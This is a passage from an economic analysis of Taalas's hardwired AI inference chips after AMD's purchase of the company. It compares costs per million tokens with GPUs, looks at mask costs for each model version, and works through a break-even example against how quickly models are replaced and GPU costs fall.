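HC1 is ahead mainly because it can produce long drafts in almost no time. Its lead may be smaller in practice, because the large model rejects more tokens in long drafts, and checking those tokens takes computation and electricity that a busy GPU could use to serve other users. With a mixture-of-experts model, each drafted token may also need different experts, so the GPU has to read more weights per check.

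An old model can do this job because it only needs to get the easy parts right. Much of any text is predictable, such as the end of a common phrase or the closing bracket in a line of code, and the large model corrects the rest. With the standard acceptance rule, the final text is as good as if the large model had written all of it, so HC1's coarse weights would slow the system down without making its answers worse.

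But the drafter has to predict what a particular large model would write. A new large model may write or reason differently, and so accept fewer guesses. With four drafted tokens, each check would yield 3.4 tokens at 80% acceptance, 2.3 at 60%, and 1.6 at 40%. The usual method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Llama 3.1 8B shares its vocabulary with the larger Llama 3.1 models, but not with Qwen or DeepSeek.

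GPU operators deal with this by replacing the drafter. According to vLLM, engineers trained a new draft model for MiniMax-M3 even though the previous generation, M2.5, already had one. These drafters use EAGLE-3, a method in which a very small model reads the large model's internal results, which usually makes its guesses more accurate than an independent model's. A hardwired drafter can't be replaced so easily, but its owner could train a LoRA adapter on text written by the new large model. Adapters do well at limited adjustments like this, though Taalas has not shown this one working. Even if it works, a small drafter that runs on the GPU and costs almost nothing to update would be hard to beat.

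### What AMD has announced and what others have suggested

AMD has not announced any of these uses for Taalas's chips. Neither its August 2026 announcement nor 박's report on the completed purchase explains how AMD would divide work between those chips and its Instinct GPUs.

The idea of dividing reading and writing between AMD's GPUs and Taalas's chips comes from commentators. The Register inferred it from AMD's plan to pair the two, and acknowledged it was speculating. Futurum also expects Taalas's technology to handle the writing for heavily used models that have stopped changing. The Register also suggested that customers might run a new model on Instinct GPUs first and move it to hardwired chips once they were satisfied. This would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong model, but the trial would use up part of the model's service life.

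In July, AMD (2026) announced such a division with a different partner, Cerebras. AMD's Helios systems, which are racks of Instinct GPUs, would process prompts, and Cerebras chips would generate the answers. Based on modelling, the two companies expect up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras chips would deliver alone. AMD has also used both techniques on its own GPUs. Its engineers have run MiniMax-M3 with prefill and decode on separate machines, and it has published speculative decoding for Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5.

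The Cerebras partnership makes it more likely that AMD will try to split the work the same way with Taalas, since AMD will already have much of the software. But Cerebras chips are programmable, so customers can switch both halves of that system to a new model on the same day, which they couldn't do with a single-model Taalas chip.

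## Whether the savings arrive before the model is replaced

The inflexibility objection can be written as one inequality. Let M be the months from a model's release to its replacement, T the turnaround time in months, V the number of tokens the buyer needs each month, s the saving on each token, and F the one-time cost of putting a new model on the chip. The hardwired chip pays if

V × s × (M − T) > F

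A month lost in the factory therefore costs as much as a month lost because customers left early.

F is not the only money at risk, because the buyer also has to pay for the chips. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and its owner expects to use it for four years. That is $625 a month, and the owner can run a dozen different models on it in that time or sell it halfway through. If the GPU became worthless when its first model retired after a year, the charge would be $2,500 a month. The owner of a hardwired chip is in that position and has to write off the whole purchase price within M − T. For N cards at a price P each, the condition becomes

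V × s × (M − T) > F + N × P

Here s is the cost of doing the work on GPUs, including the GPUs themselves, minus the running cost of the hardwired cards. It excludes the price of the cards because that is already counted on the right-hand side.

### What a million tokens costs now

Taalas puts the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 at 0.75 cents per million tokens, according to The Weekly Kaitchup. Its simulation gives 7.6 cents for DeepSeek R1. Taalas has not published the assumptions behind either number, and heise online noted in February that the card had no price.

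A GPU's cost per token is its hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour for all users combined. Umans' *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* gives the example of a GPU that rents for $4 an hour. At 1,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $1.11, and at 10,000 they cost 11 cents.

Take the H200. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning one at $1.22 an hour for a very large cloud company. At 230 tokens per second, the speed for a single user, a million tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would cost $1.47, nearly 200 times Taalas's figure. But Nvidia has reported almost 12,000 tokens per second from one H200 running a somewhat larger model, Llama 2 13B, for many users at once. At that rate:

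$1.22 ÷ (12,000 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 = 2.8 cents

Market prices suggest that 2.8 cents is about right, although Nvidia used short prompts and long conversations would slow the GPU down. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-R1 vs Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* lists the model at 3 cents. In May 2026, Groq charged 5 cents to read a million tokens and 8 cents to write a million, according to tokenmark's *deepseek-v3.1 vs llama-3.1-8b-instant*.

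| Llama 3.1 8B on | Cents per million tokens | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 0.75 | cost, claimed by Taalas |
| H200, many users | 2.8 | cost, calculated above |
| Hardware not stated | 3 | price, LLM Stats |
| Groq | 5 to read, 8 to write | price, tokenmark |
| Cerebras | 10 | price, The Weekly Kaitchup |
| H200, one user | 147 | cost, calculated above |

If Taalas's figure is right, HC1 therefore costs a little over a quarter as much per token as a busy H200. Bajic's claim of a 20-fold saving refers to the cost of building the system, not the cost per token.

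The table also suggests that some customers pay extra for speed. Cerebras charges more than three times the lowest price for the same model and answers a single user about eight times faster than an H200.

HC1's total output is uncertain too. The Next Platform reports that the card is fast without batching users together, but doesn't report how many users it can serve at once. If it serves one at a time, the per-user speed of 16,960 tokens per second is also the total, about 44 billion a month. But each token passes through the model's 32 layers in sequence, so the circuits for most layers could be processing other users' tokens. The total could then be several times higher, limited by how many users' KV caches fit in the SRAM.

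Taalas's R1 figure suggests that its simulation does overlap users in this way. A set of 34 chips writing 12,000 tokens per second for one user would produce about 31 billion tokens a month. At 7.6 cents per million tokens, that is about $2,400 a month, or $70 per card. The same calculation for HC1 gives $330 per card. It is hard to see why a newer, denser card would cost a fifth as much to own and run. The two figures would agree if the set served about five users at once.

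### DeepSeek R1 and the price of speed

R1 is a harder test for Taalas because GPUs run it very cheaply when response speed doesn't matter. The figures below are in cents per million tokens. The AMD and GB200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar*, and the GB300 figures come from the comparison already cited.

| GPU | About 95 tokens per second per user | About 165 |
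|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 5.4 | 21 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5.2 | 13.5 |

At the slower speed, all three cost less than the 7.6 cents in Taalas's simulation. AMD's own GPU, already on the market, would be the cheaper choice for an ordinary chatbot. But at 240 tokens per second per user, the GB300's cost rises to 67 cents, because it can serve only about 23 users at once instead of 690.

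The result could reverse if the two companies count tokens differently. SemiAnalysis's test has about 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output and divides the cost among all of them. Taalas may be counting only the tokens its chips write. Dividing the MI355X's cost among output tokens alone would multiply it by nine, from 5.4 cents to 49 cents per million, and Taalas would be six times cheaper. Running R1 on Taalas's chips could therefore cost anywhere from 2 cents more to 41 cents less per million tokens, which is too wide a range to base an order on.

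SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debrief 128 days later* gives a more general reason for caution, which is that a provider can reach almost any price per token by changing how long users wait and how much text the model can process at once. Most providers settle on 20 to 60 tokens per second, which is already faster than people read.

Customers who need more than that have few options. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares newer models at 200 tokens per second per user. At that speed, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, costs $1.41 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 and $5.92 on a GB200. AMD's MI355X can't reach that speed. In a second test, which imitates software agents working with long documents, none of the GPUs tested on V4 Pro reached 200 tokens per second per user. AMD could use a fast chip for these customers even if it saved nothing on ordinary work. But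 V4 Pro would need a set of about eighty chips, and Taalas has not shown that it can build such a set.

### What a new version costs

Paresh Kharya of Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, chips for a frontier model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. The ratio can't hold for small models. Meta needed about 1.46 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, which is $1.7 million at today's hourly cost for an H100. A hundredth of that is $17,000, far less than a factory would charge for a single mask.

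The comparison is also weak evidence that a chip is worth buying. A developer pays for training no matter which chips it later runs the model on, and a company that downloads Llama doesn't pay for training at all.

Published mask costs are a better guide. The most detailed are in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It describes a hardwired chip design for the larger gpt-oss model. The team laid out the full chip with commercial design software but did not manufacture it.

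The obvious way to hardwire that model is to give each weight its own small multiplying circuit. Liu and colleagues estimate that this would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, split into more than 200 different chips. Each chip would need its own full set of masks, which costs about $30 million on a 5-nanometre process, so the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

Their alternative relies on there being only 16 possible values for a 4-bit weight. Each output of a layer in gpt-oss is a sum of 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Many of those weights are equal, and if three inputs share the weight a, then

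ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ = a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Each weight has one of 16 values, so the chip can add up all the inputs that share a weight and multiply once. Each output has a separate region of circuitry for each value, and the wires above carry every input to the region for its weight. This replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16 for each output. The circuits underneath are the same everywhere, and only the pattern of the wires encodes the model.

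The whole model then fits on 16 chips, each slightly larger than HC1. The chips share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones, which cuts the estimated mask cost from $480 million to $65 million. With design work, wafers, testing and packaging, the first version would cost $184 million. Replacing the model with a retrained one of the same shape would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for masks.

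Taalas changes two layers per chip, while this design changes ten. At the same price of about $230,000 per mask, two masks would cost $460,000. Taalas also makes HC1 on an older process, for which masks are cheaper. A 34-chip set for R1 would need 68 masks, which would cost nearly $16 million at the $230,000 price. To recover that in 12 months at the most favourable saving of 41 cents per million output tokens, an operator would have to sell more than 3 trillion output tokens a month, not counting the cost of the chips.

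Liu and colleagues also estimate the first-version cost for other models:

| Model | Weights | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | $38 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million |

The first row is reasonably close to the $30 million that Taalas had spent in total when it showed HC1.

### Yearly updates and a slow GPU

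Liu and colleagues go on to compare a rack of eight such systems with a cluster of 10,000 H100 GPUs over three years. They assume that the developer updates the model once a year, so the rack needs two new versions after the first:

$186.2 million + 2 × $44.3 million = $274.8 million

The GPU cluster costs $530.4 million. The rack costs less and produces 4.44 times as many tokens, so the paper estimates its output per dollar at 8.57 times the cluster's, or 12.65 times if the model never changes.

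Developers now release models so often that yearly updates are a generous assumption. Updating every four months would mean eight new versions after the first, and the rack would cost $541 million, slightly more than the cluster. The rack would still have higher output than the cluster, but only an operator with enough demand to use that output would benefit.

A more serious problem is that the paper's figure for each H100 is only 45 tokens per second. gpt-oss uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, roughly 2.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, and an H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so even one user could in principle get about 1,300 tokens per second. A GPU serving many users should produce more in total.

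The claimed eightfold advantage depends on the slow baseline of 45 tokens per second for an H100. Each GPU costs about $53,000 over the three years, and the rack generates 2 million tokens per second. If an H100 generated 390 tokens per second, a GPU cluster with the same output as the rack would cost the same as the rack with yearly updates. At 2,000 tokens per second, 1,000 GPUs would match the rack's output for $53 million, about a fifth of the rack's cost. Hardwiring could still be cheaper at a larger scale, because a second rack needs no new masks.

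Liu and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026. The new abstract compares the design with a GPU cluster on the scale of OpenAI's and raises the advantage to 41.7 to 80.4 times, still with yearly updates. Higher volume spreads the fixed costs more thinly, so some increase is to be expected.

### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company orders 1,000 hardwired cards for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Only some of the numbers it would need are public:

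| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| M, release to replacement | 16 months | typical closed model from 2025 |
| T, final weights to full service | 4 months | two months for the chip, two to install it |
| Output of one card at full load | 44 billion tokens a month | HC1's speed for one user, taken as the total |
| Utilisation | 60% | assumption |
| Cost of the same work on GPUs | 2.8 cents per million tokens | H200 serving many users |
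| Running cost of one card | $50 a month | about $24 for electricity, the rest assumed |
| Price of one card, installed | $5,000 | assumption |
| Resale value | nothing | assumption |
| F, one-time cost of the version | $2 million | two masks, plus an assumed $1.5 million for engineering and tests |

Utilisation affects only the hardwired cards, since the company can give an idle GPU other work.

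The 1,000 cards write 26.4 trillion tokens a month. On GPUs that would cost $739,000. Subtracting $50,000 to run the cards leaves a saving of $689,000 a month, so over the 12 months of service:

12 × $689,000 = $8.3 million

The cards and the one-time cost come to $7 million. The company makes $1.3 million, but it recovers its spending only after ten months of service, when the model is 14 months old and will be replaced in two months.

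The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| None | +$1.3 million |
| Model replaced after 12 months | −$1.5 million |
| Model replaced after 24 months | +$6.8 million |
| Turnaround of 2 months | +$2.6 million |
| Turnaround of 6 months | −$0.1 million |
| Utilisation of 30% | −$3.2 million |
| Utilisation of 90% | +$5.7 million |

Turnaround matters least, although Taalas's case depends heavily on it. A turnaround two months shorter or longer changes the result by $1.4 million. A change of ten percentage points in utilisation has a slightly larger effect, and a buyer could easily misjudge utilisation by thirty points. Service life has the widest range. If the developer replaced the model after two months, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the company could lose the full $7 million.

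Utilisation and service life also tend to fall short together, because customers gradually leave a model before its official retirement. A buyer who expects 16 months at 60% utilisation may get 16 months at an average of 40%.

The size of the order matters because F is the same for any number of cards. Each card earns $3,270 more than its price over the year, so the company needs about 610 of them to recover $2 million. Those cards would generate 16 trillion tokens a month, which is about what 2,700 companies would use if each had 10,000 employees and each employee used 20,000 tokens a day. This supports the analysts' point about high volume, at least for a model this small and cheap.

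Two assumptions could be too pessimistic about Taalas. If HC1 can serve two users at full speed at once, and the company can sell the extra tokens, the profit rises to about $10 million. If customers would pay Groq's 8 cents for very fast answers, the cards would recover their cost in three and a half months. Either would decide the question in Taalas's favour, so an independent measurement of HC1's total output would be more useful to a buyer than another test of its speed for one user.

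### What the card is worth afterwards

Taalas's claimed cost of 0.75 cents depends on how long it expects a card to last. At full load, that comes to $330 a month per card. After $50 for running costs, $280 is left for the hardware. That would pay for a card priced at about $10,000 if it lasts three years, or about $3,400 if it lasts one.

If Taalas's advertised cost assumes three years of use, a customer who kept the model for only one year would pay much more. The $10,000 card would have to earn $840 a month instead of $280, and a million tokens would cost 2 cents at full load. At 60% utilisation, a million tokens would cost about 3.4 cents, more than on an H200.

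But treating an old card as worthless may be too pessimistic. Once the owner has paid for it, the card needs to earn only its $50 a month, or 0.19 cents per million tokens at 60% utilisation. A GPU owner could not match that price without a large loss. In the worked example, nearly all revenue after the tenth month is profit, as long as customers still want the model.

### How quickly rivals catch up

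The worked example assumes that GPU work costs 2.8 cents per million tokens throughout the year. In practice the cost keeps falling. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a chip that starts out ten times cheaper than its rivals loses its lead after

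ln 10 ÷ ln 13 = 0.90 years, or about 11 months

HC1's advantage over a busy H200 is a little under fourfold by the figures above, and would last only about six months.

This is a rough lower bound, because much of the fall in Epoch AI's estimate comes from better models. A small new model can often match the score of a large old one at a fraction of the cost. That helps customers who would accept a certain quality of answer from any model, but customers whose software depends on a particular model benefit only from cheaper hardware and faster code.

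Taalas can also use better models. If a new 8-billion-weight model matches an old 70-billion-weight one, Taalas can put it on its next chip and regain its lead, leaving only the chips it has already sold at a disadvantage. So the 11 months are a reasonable guide to how quickly one chip could lose its advantage with customers who switch freely, but not to how long the approach can stay competitive.

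The cost of running the same model falls more slowly, though still fast. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, R1 costs 59 cents per million tokens on an H100 and 8.2 cents on a GB200, at 54 tokens per second per user. The GB200 came out roughly two and a half years after the H100, so this sevenfold fall works out to slightly more than a halving each year. At 100 tokens per second per user, the difference is twentyfold.

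Companies that sell inference report smaller gains. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* describes how DeepInfra, a cloud company, cut the cost of a large model from 20 to 10 cents by moving to the newer generation, and reports a fourfold improvement after adding 4-bit weights. The trade publication Converge Digest reports that software alone raised the GB200's performance by up to five times in four months, although "up to" probably means the best case.

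Small models like Llama 3.1 8B may benefit less. The GB200's large gain on R1 comes partly from closely linking 72 GPUs, which a model that fits on one GPU doesn't need. When memory speed is the limit, a B200 is 1.7 times as fast as an H200 but costs 1.4 times as much per hour, so each token is only about 15% cheaper.

Even a modest decline would change the worked example, however. Suppose GPU work costs 2.8 cents per million tokens on the day the cards enter service, and then falls steadily:

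| Fall in GPU cost over the year of service | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| None | +$1.3 million |
| 27% | about zero |
| Half | −$1.2 million |
| 13-fold | −$4.4 million |

These losses apply to a company that could otherwise rent GPUs at the current price. If the company would instead have bought GPUs at the start, only better software would lower its bill, because later, cheaper GPUs would not change what it had already paid.

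Rivals can also copy part of what makes Taalas's chips cheap without tying each chip to one model. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) argue that mainstream GPUs have far too much arithmetic capacity for generating tokens and too little memory to hold a modern model. They propose decoding chips with less arithmetic capacity and more memory. Such a chip would still have to read its weights from memory, so it would be unlikely to match HC1's speed for a single user. But its owner could switch models, and so would not have to recover the purchase price before the first model was retired.
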